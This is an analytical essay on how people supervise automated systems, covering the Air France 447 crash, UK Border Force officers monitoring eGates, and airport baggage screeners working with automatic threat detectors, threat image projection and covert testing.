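On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, published its *Final Report* on the flight in 2012, after recovering the flight recorders from the sea floor.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots remain |
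| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Because the speed readings were inconsistent, the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and switched the controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilots took over an aircraft flying level at about 35,000 feet, at night, with unreliable speed readings and controls that behaved differently from those they were used to. The readings stayed wrong for about a minute at most.

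Both co-pilots noticed the problem. One said at once that he had the controls, and the other soon remarked that they had lost the speeds. But they did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to set a known pitch and thrust. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague told him to go back down, but he only partly corrected the climb. Less than a minute after the disconnection, the aircraft was stalling, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying mostly kept it up, and the crew never identified the stall.

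The aircraft's systems made this harder to work out. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it showed a command to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, so the right action seemed to set it off. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had less than three minutes left to make sense of all this.

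Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, attribute the crash to the out-of-the-loop problem. The crew's poor understanding of the situation fits that explanation, but the accident is weak evidence that skills fade with disuse. According to the BEA, the co-pilots had never been trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they had no such skills to lose. The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and those crews had kept control despite the difficult handover. A single crash cannot show how much automation had weakened this crew's skills.

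### What practice restores

Practice by hand could preserve both the ability to notice failures and the ability to handle them. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control made people better at noticing later failures, but the experiment did not test how well they handled them. The best evidence on handling is the difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots. It suggests that regular flying keeps manual control accurate, but it does not show how much practice would restore a skill that had already declined. If Casner and colleagues are right about what pilots find difficult, an hour of steering by hand while relying on the map display for navigation would exercise the wrong skill, and pilots would also have to practise without the map.

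Simulator training reliably teaches pilots to respond correctly to failures they expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular training covers. When the emergencies came as they do in training, the pilots responded appropriately and much alike. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised carrying out the response many times, but when a training session announces the emergency in advance, they don't practise recognising it or choosing what to do.

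Less predictable training seems to help pilots handle surprise failures. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise the same control failures, one group in a fixed and predictable way and the other with more variety and less warning. Pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures during training, but understood and handled a surprise failure better in the test. An airline that judged its training by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have preferred the predictable version. The groups were small and the test came soon after the training, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasts.

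## Officers who supervise automated passport gates

Unlike a pilot whose autopilot disconnects, an officer supervising an eGate may get no warning when it accepts an impostor, because the gate opens just as it does for the passport's real owner. Border Force, the part of the British Home Office that checks people arriving in the country, has used eGates since 2008. Independent inspectors have examined how its officers supervise the gates, mostly through video interviews in 2020 and 2021, and then by watching officers at work in 2023.

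### One crossing

The traveller first places the photo page of a passport on a reader, which checks the page's security features and reads the printed code needed to open the chip inside the passport. The reader then tests whether the chip is genuine and unaltered. This is the most important check of the document, according to Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), because it shows that the photograph on the chip can be trusted. A camera photographs the traveller, and an algorithm compares the picture with the one on the chip. The system also searches databases, such as watchlists. The gate opens if every check succeeds; otherwise, the traveller usually has to see an officer.

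The face comparison produces a score, and the gate accepts anyone who scores above a threshold. The threshold works like an observer's criterion. A higher one stops more impostors but also sends more genuine travellers to the referrals desk. Neal (2022), in *An inspection of ePassport gates*, reports a Home Office manager's explanation that the department sets the threshold to keep rejections manageable while remaining confident that the border is secure. The number of officers available at the desk may therefore influence how readily the gate accepts a face.

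The Home Office did not give the inspectors the error rates of the gates then in use. The inspectors did see a forecast that a planned upgrade would keep false rejections below 0.1%. Neal's report gives the forecast for false acceptances as both 0.01% and one in 100,000 impostor attempts. But 0.01% is one in 10,000, ten times the second figure, so it is unclear which was intended.

Even with a correct rate, it would be impossible to calculate how many impostors get through, because nobody knows how many try. Frontex also notes that published rates are normally for passive impostors, who make no effort to look like the passport's owner. Someone who buys or borrows a passport has good reason to choose one with a similar face, so the rate for real impostors is probably higher.

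### Three posts around the gates

The roving officer stands near the queue, watches people as they approach and can stop and question anyone. Border Force created this post in 2015, when it began a trial that let accompanied children aged 12 to 17 use the gates. The officer was there mainly to protect children, but the job has grown to include looking for smuggling, immigration offences and terrorism.

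The monitoring officer watches live video of up to ten gates on a screen. At ports with more than five gates, this officer mainly makes sure that only one person enters a gate at a time, deals with watchlist matches and reports faults. These tasks don't include comparing every accepted face with its passport photograph. An officer might notice an obvious mismatch, but even officers who stayed alert and did these tasks perfectly could catch almost no false acceptances.

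Adding that task would be difficult because the officer may have very little time for each traveller. Roughly, if ten gates each let someone through every 20 seconds, 30 travellers would pass the officer every minute. The officer would have two seconds for each and would see 900 in half an hour. Border Force's operating procedure nevertheless states that the monitoring officer is not a "machine minder". It gives the officer the same responsibilities for safeguarding, customs and counterterrorism as a colleague at a desk, who can take as long as a passenger requires.

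Under the operating procedure, the referrals officer must assume that anyone the gates reject may be an impostor. According to the procedure, up to 75% of rejections are due to failed face recognition. The desk has equipment that compares the traveller's face with the passport again. In interviews for the earlier inspection, officers said that they used this equipment regularly and found it valuable. Neal's inspectors did not see anyone use it when they watched officers at three airports in 2023, possibly because many people were sent to the desk over out-of-date immigration records, which a face comparison cannot resolve. The difference is still a reason for caution about findings based only on interviews.

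Officers also depend on airport employees, called hosts, who direct people to the right queue and show them how to use the gates. Heathrow withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020 to save money. Passengers carrying babies then got into the gates at Terminal 2, which are meant to admit one person at a time. Border Force said officers caught them each time, but it closed the terminal's gates on 13 September. It reopened them two days later, after the airport had assigned four or five employees to the hall. Officers probably did so well because a parent holding a baby is easy to see on a screen.

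### How many gates, and for how long

In field tests that Frontex describes, one officer could typically supervise three to ten arrival gates. Frontex concluded from experience that an officer should watch no more than seven gates on arrivals or ten on departures. In 2015 the UK assigned five gates to each officer, France and the Netherlands three, and Portugal seven.

Border Force doubled its limit to ten gates per officer in 2017, after a review that aimed to automate many of the monitoring officer's decisions. The new limit is above what Frontex recommends for gates that check people entering a country, as British gates do. The change may be reasonable if officers have less to decide at each gate. Frontex suggests that an officer could manage more gates if the screen showed less information, as long as it still showed what border control requires. But it is hard to know in advance what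 information an officer will need to recognise a rare failure, and a simpler screen may remove the detail that would have raised suspicion.

Frontex recommends that an officer watch the gates for no more than 30 minutes when travellers arrive continuously, and suggests that officers swap tasks every 20 to 30 minutes. It allows longer watches when traffic is moderate or flight schedules create pauses. The British procedure also recommends 30 minutes and sets an upper limit of one hour. These limits are a precaution against the vigilance decrement, though pauses in traffic may not give officers much rest if they still have to watch the screen.

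Officers said during the earlier inspection that they rarely kept to the limits. One had monitored gates for up to three hours. Another considered three or four hours fine and still felt effective, while a third struggled to concentrate after two. Without feedback on misses, officers' sense of their own effectiveness is weak evidence of how well they perform.

### Three airports in May 2023

Neal's inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted in May 2023, partly to see whether the Home Office had acted on the earlier inspection. The table compares what they found with the guidance.

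| | Guidance | Findings in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a monitoring watch | 30 minutes, and never more than an hour | 1 hour 45 minutes at Stansted, and almost two hours at Luton by one officer's account |
| Roving officers when more than ten gates are open | At least two | One at Stansted, with 30 gates open |
| Gates per monitoring officer | Up to ten in Britain; no more than seven on arrivals according to Frontex | Three officers at the monitoring station at Stansted, with 30 gates open |

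The long watches at Stansted were partly planned. Officers there said the roster usually gave them about 90 minutes at the screen. At Luton, the airport was so busy that managers often gave other work to the officer who was due to take over. Telling individual officers to take their breaks would not have solved either problem.

A local risk assessment at Stansted required roving officers to have a higher level of personal safety training because the area around the gates could become crowded. Too few people on duty had this training, which was the main reason managers gave for having only one roving officer. They also confirmed that the gates had sometimes operated without any roving officers.

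Roving officers who were present often had other things to do. At Luton they opened barriers for airline crew and explained how to use the gates. At Heathrow, inspectors watched one roving officer for 20 minutes and saw no contact with any passenger. This officer told them that the monitoring officer would spot unaccompanied children, but Border Force's guidance gives that job to the roving officer at a terminal of that size. Several people supervising the same gates provide less protection if each expects another to notice a problem.

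Others did the job well by noticing things before the gate made a decision. One roving officer looked at the passport of someone entitled to use the gates, saw that pages were missing and called in a forgery specialist. Another arranged for a party of 35 schoolchildren and two teachers to pass through together.

Inspectors at Stansted counted four gate outages in two hours. One lasted two minutes, and the longest put five gates out of action for about 15 minutes. Monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the equipment, which left them less time to watch travellers. Frequent outages might remind officers that the gates can fail, but they are poor practice for noticing false acceptances, because a gate that accepts the wrong person appears to be working normally.

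At one point, a gate's exit doors stuck open, so somebody could have walked through unchecked. A monitoring officer noticed immediately, left the station and intercepted a passenger, then asked a colleague whether the system had cleared the last person to use that gate. It had, and the passenger went on. The officer was right to check, since the open doors didn't show whether the passenger had been cleared. But Frontex advises monitoring officers not to leave their stations, because the other gates continue to operate. It expects them to alert a colleague on the floor instead, and requires a communication system if the two work apart.

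Officers at Heathrow and Stansted could not always call a colleague easily. Monitoring officers at Heathrow had no radios, so they shouted or waved to the roving officer. A referrals officer there had to leave the desk to deal with a passenger who was the subject of an alert. A monitoring officer used a mobile phone to tell the control room, and a manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. At Luton, all the officers around the gates had radios and could reach each other immediately.

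### The Home Office's replies

The earlier inspection had recommended the one-hour limit. The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) accepted the recommendation and reported that the department had reissued its instructions to managers. By May 2023 the department considered the matter closed, but that month officers at all three airports told inspectors that they regularly exceeded an hour. Managers evidently still lacked the staff to follow the instructions.

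The department had rejected a recommendation to ensure that at least two roving officers were available when more than ten gates were open. It kept this as guidance but let managers on the ground decide. This flexibility is reasonable, since a quiet hall and a full one may need different numbers of officers, but it does not explain why Stansted had one roving officer when the queue stretched beyond its designated area.

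In its reply to the 2023 inspection, the Home Office (2024) accepted both points. It promised that local managers would address them, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery", with a target date of 31 March 2024. It partly accepted a recommendation to give every officer around the gates a radio, and promised a review. It also reported that it had developed a new system to restore the detailed data about each gate that local managers lost when the department changed its border software. Better data would not by itself make watches shorter, and the reply records what the department promised to do.

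### What the inspectors did not measure

The inspectors measured working conditions, but not how many impostors or trafficked travellers the officers missed. A long watch probably makes an officer less attentive, and one roving officer cannot see as much of a crowded hall as two. The findings therefore justify concern about the staffing. They do not show how much harm it did, because the inspectors had no figures comparing misses in the first half hour of a watch with those in the second hour, or detections with one roving officer on duty with those when there were two.

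The Home Office counts control breaches, in which a passenger gets through a gate in error. It gave the earlier inspection records of 60 breaches since 2018, most of them caused by gate failures. The gates had handled more than 260 million passengers between 2008 and July 2020, so breaches appear to be very rare, although the count includes only those that somebody noticed.

Officers' impressions can't replace counts. One officer told the earlier inspection that the gates were down about 30% of the time, while the department's data showed them available more than 99% of the time. Local officers may have remembered the worst days, or the central figures may have omitted short interruptions like those at Stansted. If people can disagree this much about whether a gate is working, we should have little confidence in their estimates of how often it accepts the wrong person.

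The nearest thing to an experiment was a three-week study at Heathrow Terminal 2 in September 2019. Home Office analysts compared a dedicated team of roving officers, who had extra training in behaviour and border security, with officers who lacked that training and were not permanently assigned to the role. In 27 hours of observation, the trained officers approached 258 passengers, compared with 82 for the others. They also detained 17 people for further enquiries, compared with three, and recorded 43 longer conversations, compared with 18.

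These figures suggest that dedicated, trained officers are more active. But the analysts watched them for more hours than the other officers, and did not test whether the difference in approaches could be due to chance. About half of the interactions were with people whose nationality did not allow them to use the gates. The analysts also recorded what officers did but not whether they were right, so the difference could reflect better detection or a greater readiness to stop people.

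Border authorities could test the gates and officers directly by sending people through with passports belonging to others who look like them, and recording how many the machine and the officers each stopped. Frontex recommends that authorities commission authorised attacks on their systems to find weaknesses. Including officers in these tests would show what share of impostors they catch, provided they did not know when a test was coming. Authorities could also keep some of the photographs taken at the gates for a short time and have specialists recheck them, though Frontex warns that storing such personal data requires strict limits and safeguards.

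### What a matching face leaves out

Face recognition can at best establish that the traveller is the person in the passport. Someone whom a trafficker has threatened or deceived may carry a genuine passport and match its photo. For detecting coercion, the comparison has a d′ of zero. It gives the same range of scores to people who travel freely as to people who do not, so no threshold can separate the two groups. A better algorithm would only confirm the victim's identity more reliably. Watchlists help only if the authorities already know about the trafficker or victim.

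Children present a similar problem because the gate can read a child's age from the passport but cannot establish whether the adult nearby has the right to take the child abroad. At ports with five gates or fewer, where Border Force does not require a roving officer, the monitoring officer receives a message requesting approval for each child. The guidance suggests comparing the child's surname with those of adults in neighbouring gates, but acknowledges that a parent may have a different name. An adult with the same surname may also lack permission to travel with the child. The earlier inspection concluded that any safeguarding by monitoring officers was likely to be "perfunctory at best", since they could not practically talk to people using the gates.

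Officers make these decisions because the gate does not collect the evidence needed. A roving officer can see that a child avoids the adult beside them, or that one person holds everyone's passports, and can ask the travellers where they are going. Officers may still find nothing. Border Force told inspectors that exploitation has usually not begun when victims arrive, and that some victims expect a real job. A traveller who believes the job is real may show no fear and give consistent answers.

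Such cases are so rare that it is hard to judge how well officers do. In 2016 a Home Office child-protection team reviewed the gates and found many officers sceptical that a roving officer could identify children at risk. The team had heard of no new examples in recent months, which could mean either that very few such children were passing through or that officers were missing them.

Figures from Glasgow airport offer some evidence that officers find more victims of modern slavery when they talk to every passenger. Officers there closed the gates for flights they considered high-risk, including those from Bucharest, so that everyone on board had to meet an officer. Between April 2018 and December 2020, they identified 137 potential victims who were British or EU nationals. That was more than a third of the 395 identified at all the ports with gates, and more than twice the 60 identified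 at Heathrow.

The comparison is striking but imperfect. Glasgow chose the flights because officers already suspected them, so victims were probably more common on board. It also had help from a specialist charity from December 2019, and the figures count suspected victims, not confirmed ones. The national records also did not show whether officers had found someone at the gates or at an ordinary desk, so they could hardly have revealed whether gates make victims harder to identify. The Home Office's statement in 2022 that it had seen no evidence of such an effect is therefore not very reassuring.

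One organisation told inspectors that gates should not be used at all if safeguarding comes first. The Home Office argues that the gates free officers to concentrate on higher-risk passengers. Officers at Glasgow show how this could work. They leave the gates open for most flights, but close them for a few and question every passenger. But this approach protects only people on flights that officers have reason to suspect, and it requires enough officers to staff the desks when the gates are closed. Staff also believed that Glasgow's success had pushed some trafficking to Edinburgh.

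### Gates that do not need the passport

The Home Office has since extended the gates to younger passengers. In May 2023 the minimum age was 12, with a trial for children aged ten and over at some ports. In summer 2026 the department lowered it to eight, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Children must be at least 120 centimetres tall and, until they are 18, travel with an adult, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE-UK travel* (2026). This saves families from queuing at a desk, but fewer children talk to an officer there.

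On 6 October 2026 Border Force began introducing gates that recognise travellers without reading their passports, following a three-week trial at Manchester in October 2025. A camera photographs the traveller, and the system checks the picture against passport, immigration and travel records. If it needs more evidence, the traveller has to put the passport on the reader or see an officer. British citizens at East Midlands airport are the first to use the system. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects it to reach everyone eligible at 13 airports by early 2027 (*Contactless EGates*, 2026).

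Removing the passport may change the face comparison itself. A gate that reads a passport knows whose photograph to compare with the traveller, so it makes one comparison. A system without that information may have to search many records. If each comparison with the wrong person has a probability f of producing a match, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N records is

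1 − (1 − f)^N.

If the false-match rate for one comparison is 0.01%, the chance of at least one false match is about 2% in a search of 200 records and 63% in a search of 10,000. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring a higher match score or by searching only the records of people expected on recent flights. The false-acceptance rate of the old gates is therefore a poor guide to how the new gates will perform, unless the authorities test the new gates under operating conditions.

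The Home Office has promised that officers will continue to monitor every gate, but the promise does not specify how many gates each officer will watch, or for how long. In tests, the new system was up to 25% faster. If each crossing took a quarter less time, the officer with ten gates in the earlier calculation would have one and a half seconds for each traveller instead of two. East Midlands had five gates in 2021. If it still has five or fewer, Border Force's guidance as it stood then would not require a roving officer, and the monitoring officer would have to do the check on accompanying adults.

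### When the gates have to close

Supervision also depends on having enough officers to do the work by hand. Frontex recommends responding to a system failure by opening one or two gates and having officers check passports at the supervision station, or by sending everyone to the ordinary desks. It warned in 2015 that this would become harder as automation became the main way of checking travellers, because there might not be enough officers or desks. In Britain, the head of Border Force, Phil Douglas, intends that "almost everybody" will use some kind of eGate, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*.

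The EU's Entry/Exit System records fingerprints and photographs of travellers from outside the EU. Shortly before it started, Mediafax's *Verificările biometrice pentru vizitarea UE ar putea dura încă nouă luni*, citing The Guardian, described the timetable for the Channel crossings. Only a minority of travellers would have to register from 12 October 2025, and full compliance would begin on 12 April 2026. Eurostar and Eurotunnel expected that, for a further 90 days, the system could be scaled back under the direction of French border authorities if it broke down. Immigration officers would supervise the collection of fingerprints and photographs throughout.

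This timetable gave operators time to correct faults and let traffic keep moving if the equipment failed. It was a plan, so it does not show how many officers supervised the equipment in 2026 or how often they scaled back the checks. It does show that a border authority may respond to a failure by having the machine do fewer checks instead of having officers do all its work. An authority that has given up most of its desks may have no other way to keep the queue moving.

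## Screeners and automatic detection at baggage checkpoints

Airport screeners examine images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. Like officers at eGates, they work with a machine that does its own check, and most will never meet a real attacker. But researchers can test screeners with images whose contents are known to the researchers, and airports can insert fictional threats among the real bags. The evidence on how often screeners miss a threat, and how a machine affects this, is therefore much better than the evidence on eGate officers.

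### From the scanner to the search table

Older checkpoint scanners show a bag from one angle and newer ones from two. The most recent use computed tomography (CT) to produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate, according to CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening. Software then searches the image for explosives, mainly by their material, and for other prohibited items, such as guns and knives, by their shape. If it finds something suspicious, it raises an alarm and usually draws a frame around the item.

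The screener clears or rejects each bag, within 15 seconds at many airports. Rejected bags go to a secondary search, where a colleague opens them or tests them for traces of explosives. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that advanced two-view explosives detectors have hit rates of 75 to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6 to 20%. They expect CT to bring false alarms below 5%. Even at 5%, a checkpoint screening 10,000 bags a day would have about 500 alarms, practically all of them false.

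At an airport, software can mark suspicious areas while a screener views every image. The screener may be free to dismiss a mark after examining it on the screen, or may have to send every marked bag to a secondary search. With alarm-only viewing, the software clears the bags in which it finds nothing, and the screener sees only the others. The software can also clear each bag or send it to a search without anyone looking at the image.

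The choice of which images a screener views, if any, determines which of the machine's errors a person can correct. A screener who views every image can find threats that the software missed and dismiss its false alarms. One who views only the images that set off an alarm can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch missed threats. If the machine decides alone, people discover its false alarms when they search the bags, but they never see its misses.

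### Alarms that screeners dismiss

Screeners who view every image may still use the machine's warnings poorly. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives built into laptops and other electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no aid. A second group also saw them in trays but had a simulated explosives detector, and a third had the detector but saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and 34 of the 336 harmless images.

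| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False marks that screeners dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Together, these figures imply that screeners with the detector found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in packed bags, although the detector had marked 75% in each case. The detector did help with trays, since screeners without it found fewer bombs there. It also nearly doubled false alarms, from about 5% of harmless images to about 9%, judging by the published figures. No group examined packed bags without the detector, so the experiment does not show whether it helped with those.

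Huegli and colleagues attribute the dismissed alarms to a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who meet many false alarms stop acting on true ones. Only 12 of the detector's 46 marks were correct. But screeners dismissed far more of the false marks than the correct ones, so they were not ignoring marks indiscriminately. They may have been unable to recognise a bomb among the parts of a computer. In that case they would have done better to defer to the detector. Rejecting every marked bag would have caught about 6 more of the 16 bombs in packed bags and caused about 31 more unnecessary searches. That is worthwhile if missing a bomb is more than about five times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

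How often screeners follow alarms depends on how often the alarms are correct. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 122 screeners used detectors with three levels of reliability. The detectors helped little when screeners were already good at finding the targets, and more when they were not. When a detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. At real checkpoints, almost no alarms are correct, excluding those for test images, so screeners may be more tempted to dismiss them.

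The table uses the 2022 results for packed bags to roughly compare the different arrangements. It assumes that a secondary search always finds the bomb and that screeners would behave as they did in the experiment.

| Arrangement | Bombs found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image and may dismiss marks | 39% | 4% |
| Screener views only marked images and may dismiss marks | 35% | 1% |
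| Machine decides alone | 75% | 10% |
| Every marked bag goes to a search, and the screener views the rest | 80% | 13% |

For these bombs, whether screeners can dismiss alarms matters much more than whether they see every image. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, had already concluded that airports should consider acting automatically on the machine's alarm instead of having screeners resolve it on the screen. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every marked bag while having screeners continue to look at all the images. This would take more time and staff, because three times as many harmless bags would be searched as when screeners could dismiss alarms.

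The comparison understates what screeners can contribute when bombs are easier to recognise. In the 2025 experiment, screeners found between 90% and 93% of bombs with a detector that marked 75% of them, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. The table also leaves out guns and knives, which the detector in the 2022 experiment never marked. Screeners who viewed only marked images would have seen none of the 32 images containing these weapons.

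### A mark in the wrong place

A detector designed to find only explosives can also affect how well people find other weapons. It may mark a harmless object in a bag that has a knife somewhere else, an error that researchers call a miscue. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on 112 professional screeners and analysed data from 99 of them. Each screener examined 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives.

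In every group, the simulated detector marked 48 of the bombs and made 32 errors. In one group, all the errors were marks on harmless bags. In another, all were miscues, half in bags with guns and half in bags with knives. A third group had 16 errors of each kind. Screeners knew the overall false-alarm rate but not how the errors were divided between the two kinds.

Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher when all the detector's errors were on harmless bags than when some or all were miscues. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise. Detection of bombs did not differ reliably between the groups. In all three groups, screeners' false-alarm rate on harmless bags was no higher than the detector's rate of 7%.

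Averaging over all the knives may hide a larger effect. In the group whose errors were all miscues, only half of the knife bags had a mark. If the marks affected only those bags, an overall difference of 8 points means a difference of about 16 points in them. Screeners in this group also had an advantage they would not have at work, because every wrong mark they saw was in a bag with a gun or knife. Once they decided a mark was wrong, they had reason to keep searching, which may be why they did no worse on knives than the group with half as many miscues.

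The mark probably draws screeners' attention to one object and leads them to stop searching too early. A screener who finds the marked object harmless may feel finished with the bag. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they find one abnormality and overlook another. Screeners in the groups with miscues took no longer than the others, even though they had an extra object to examine in some bags, which is consistent with this explanation.

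The 2025 experiment had no group without a detector, so it does not show that an explosives detector always makes people worse at finding knives. The 2022 experiment had such a group and showed no harm to detection of guns or knives, but its detector never marked a bag containing either. Together, the results suggest that screeners can keep looking for knives while using an explosives detector, as long as it does not point them to the wrong part of the bag.

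Sending every marked bag to a search would reduce the problem only if the search covered the whole bag. A test for traces of explosives could correctly find none and leave the knife in the bag. Written instructions may help when screeners resolve alarms on the screen. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, found that a protocol for resolving alarms this way could improve detection with three-dimensional images.

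### Seeing only the alarmed images

An advantage of alarm-only viewing is that threats are much more common among the images the screener sees. Suppose 10 of 10,000 bags contain a knife, and the software detects 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the screener viewed every bag, 0.1% of the images would contain a knife. With alarm-only viewing, the screener would see about 509 images, and nearly 2% would contain a knife. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect and leave more time for each image.

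Screeners would not see the tenth knife, or any object that the software does not look for, however obvious it might be to a person. They would also see fewer ordinary bags, which could make it harder to notice anything unusual. Unless the airport rechecks a large random sample of the cleared images, it has no routine way to discover that the software has started to miss a particular kind of weapon.

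*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested 18 graduate students on subway security screening, in groups of six, with aids that were right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases. Prohibited items appeared in 30% of the images. In one mode, a version of alarm-only viewing, the computer hid the images it judged safe. The most reliable aid left about 34 of every 100 images to check, but it hid about 3 of the 30 prohibited items. The least reliable aid hid about 9 of the 30.

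Students with the 70% aid told Zhou that letting it hide images was unacceptable, while those with the 90% aid were willing to rely on it. An aid that hides one prohibited item in ten would still be a poor choice for an airport. Zhou did not compare detection when the aid hid images with detection when students saw every image, because the tasks were too different.

When students saw every image with a simple "danger" or "safe" label, their d′ was above the aid's at all three levels of reliability, but the advantage shrank from about 70% to 11% as the aid became more reliable. When the 90% reliable aid also showed how certain it was, students did worse than the aid alone, with a d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56. These results are tentative because the groups were small. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which overstates people's contribution. No group worked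 without an aid, so the experiment did not measure how much the aid improved screening.

### Fictional threats in real bags

Threat image projection, or TIP, measures screeners' performance during ordinary work. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides about the bag as usual. The software records each insertion, so it can count every response as a hit or a miss. If the screener rejects the bag, the software can reveal that the threat was fictional, so that nobody searches for it.

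Together with covert tests, TIP raises the share of bags that appear to contain a threat to about 2 to 4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. At that rate, a screener must view 2,500 to 5,000 bags to encounter 100 threats. If the screener finds 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 71% to 87%. Results for one type of threat are less precise. At the airport in the 2025 experiment, about a quarter of the projected threats were knives. A screener who found 20 of 25 knives would also have an 80% hit rate, but the interval would be 61% to 91%. TIP can therefore measure a whole airport's performance much more precisely than one person's.

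Managers also need each screener's false-alarm rate, which they can estimate from real bags because almost all of those are harmless. The hit rate is reliable only if the inserted threats look real. If inserting a threat into a bag image leaves visible traces, screeners may learn to spot the traces instead of the weapons, and the hit rate will be too high. Researchers at CASRA have studied this problem repeatedly, most recently in 2025.

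TIP probably improves detection as well as testing it, because screeners see threats more often, but the evidence is indirect. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit is mostly for the types of threat that the software projects. If so, the Department for Transport, which controls the image library in Britain, may influence which weapons screeners there find. A better test would compare how often the same screeners catch real test objects with TIP switched on and off.

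A good TIP score also does not show that the whole checkpoint works. No physical weapon passes through the scanner, so the score measures the screener's performance, not that of the detector or the secondary search. If screeners saw only the bags that triggered an alarm, the score would provide no information about threats in bags the software had cleared.

### Covert tests in the United States

Covert testers carry test weapons through a checkpoint without warning the staff, which tests the equipment, the screener and the search together. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose office oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), ran such tests in 2015 and 2017. The results were poor, but the exact figures are secret.

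Roth (2016), then the inspector general, told a Senate committee that the 2015 test results were "troubling and disappointing". The tests covered passenger-screening software as well as screeners' performance, so they were not only about bags. In other testimony, Roth said that technology, procedures and people had all failed, and that the results were consistent across every airport.

The one-paragraph unclassified summary of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and mentions eight recommendations without describing them.

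The percentages people usually quote come from the press. Bannister (2017), in *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%*, reported that undercover officers got mock knives, guns and explosives through more than 70% of the time in 2017, compared with 95% in 2015. The official summary contains neither figure. It is hard to judge whether the change was a dramatic improvement, as Bannister called it, without knowing how many attempts there were and whether the tests were equally difficult.

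Even exact test results would not show how often screeners overlook a weapon on the screen, because a weapon may also get through when the machine fails to raise an alarm or when the search misses an object that the screener noticed. Testers may also deliberately look for weak points, so their success rate is not an estimate of an ordinary smuggler's.

Later official reports have disclosed no more about covert test results. The US Congress's audit office examined TSA's own covert tests but left the results out of its public report (GAO, 2019). It did find that TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months to assign an office to start fixing a weakness the tests had revealed.

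### What regulators allowed in 2025 and 2026

In TSA's public descriptions of CT screening, officers still examine images alongside the software. Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025) cites TSA's account of officers rotating three-dimensional images while AI identifies potential threats. In an earlier announcement, TSA (2020) praised the images because officers could often clear items without opening the bag. Clearing items this way is convenient for passengers, but it depends on the judgement that failed in the 2022 experiment, where screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms.

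TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 locations by July 2026, according to Daily Passport (2026). The number of scanners does not show how officers use them, and TSA's descriptions do not establish that officers may view only the bags that trigger an alarm. TSA has also approved a trial of baggage screening software from Pangiam (ITPro, *TSA greenlights trials for Pangiam’s AI-based baggage screening solution in Arlington*). A Pangiam executive said the software would let officers focus on the riskiest bags, but this is a goal for the software and does not show that officers have stopped viewing the others.

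British officials have been interested in alarm-only viewing for some time. In a presentation for the Department for Transport, Parker (2019) listed "image only on alarm" among possible developments. In 2024 the department invited applications for a project on resolving alarms at checkpoints (Bielby, 2024).

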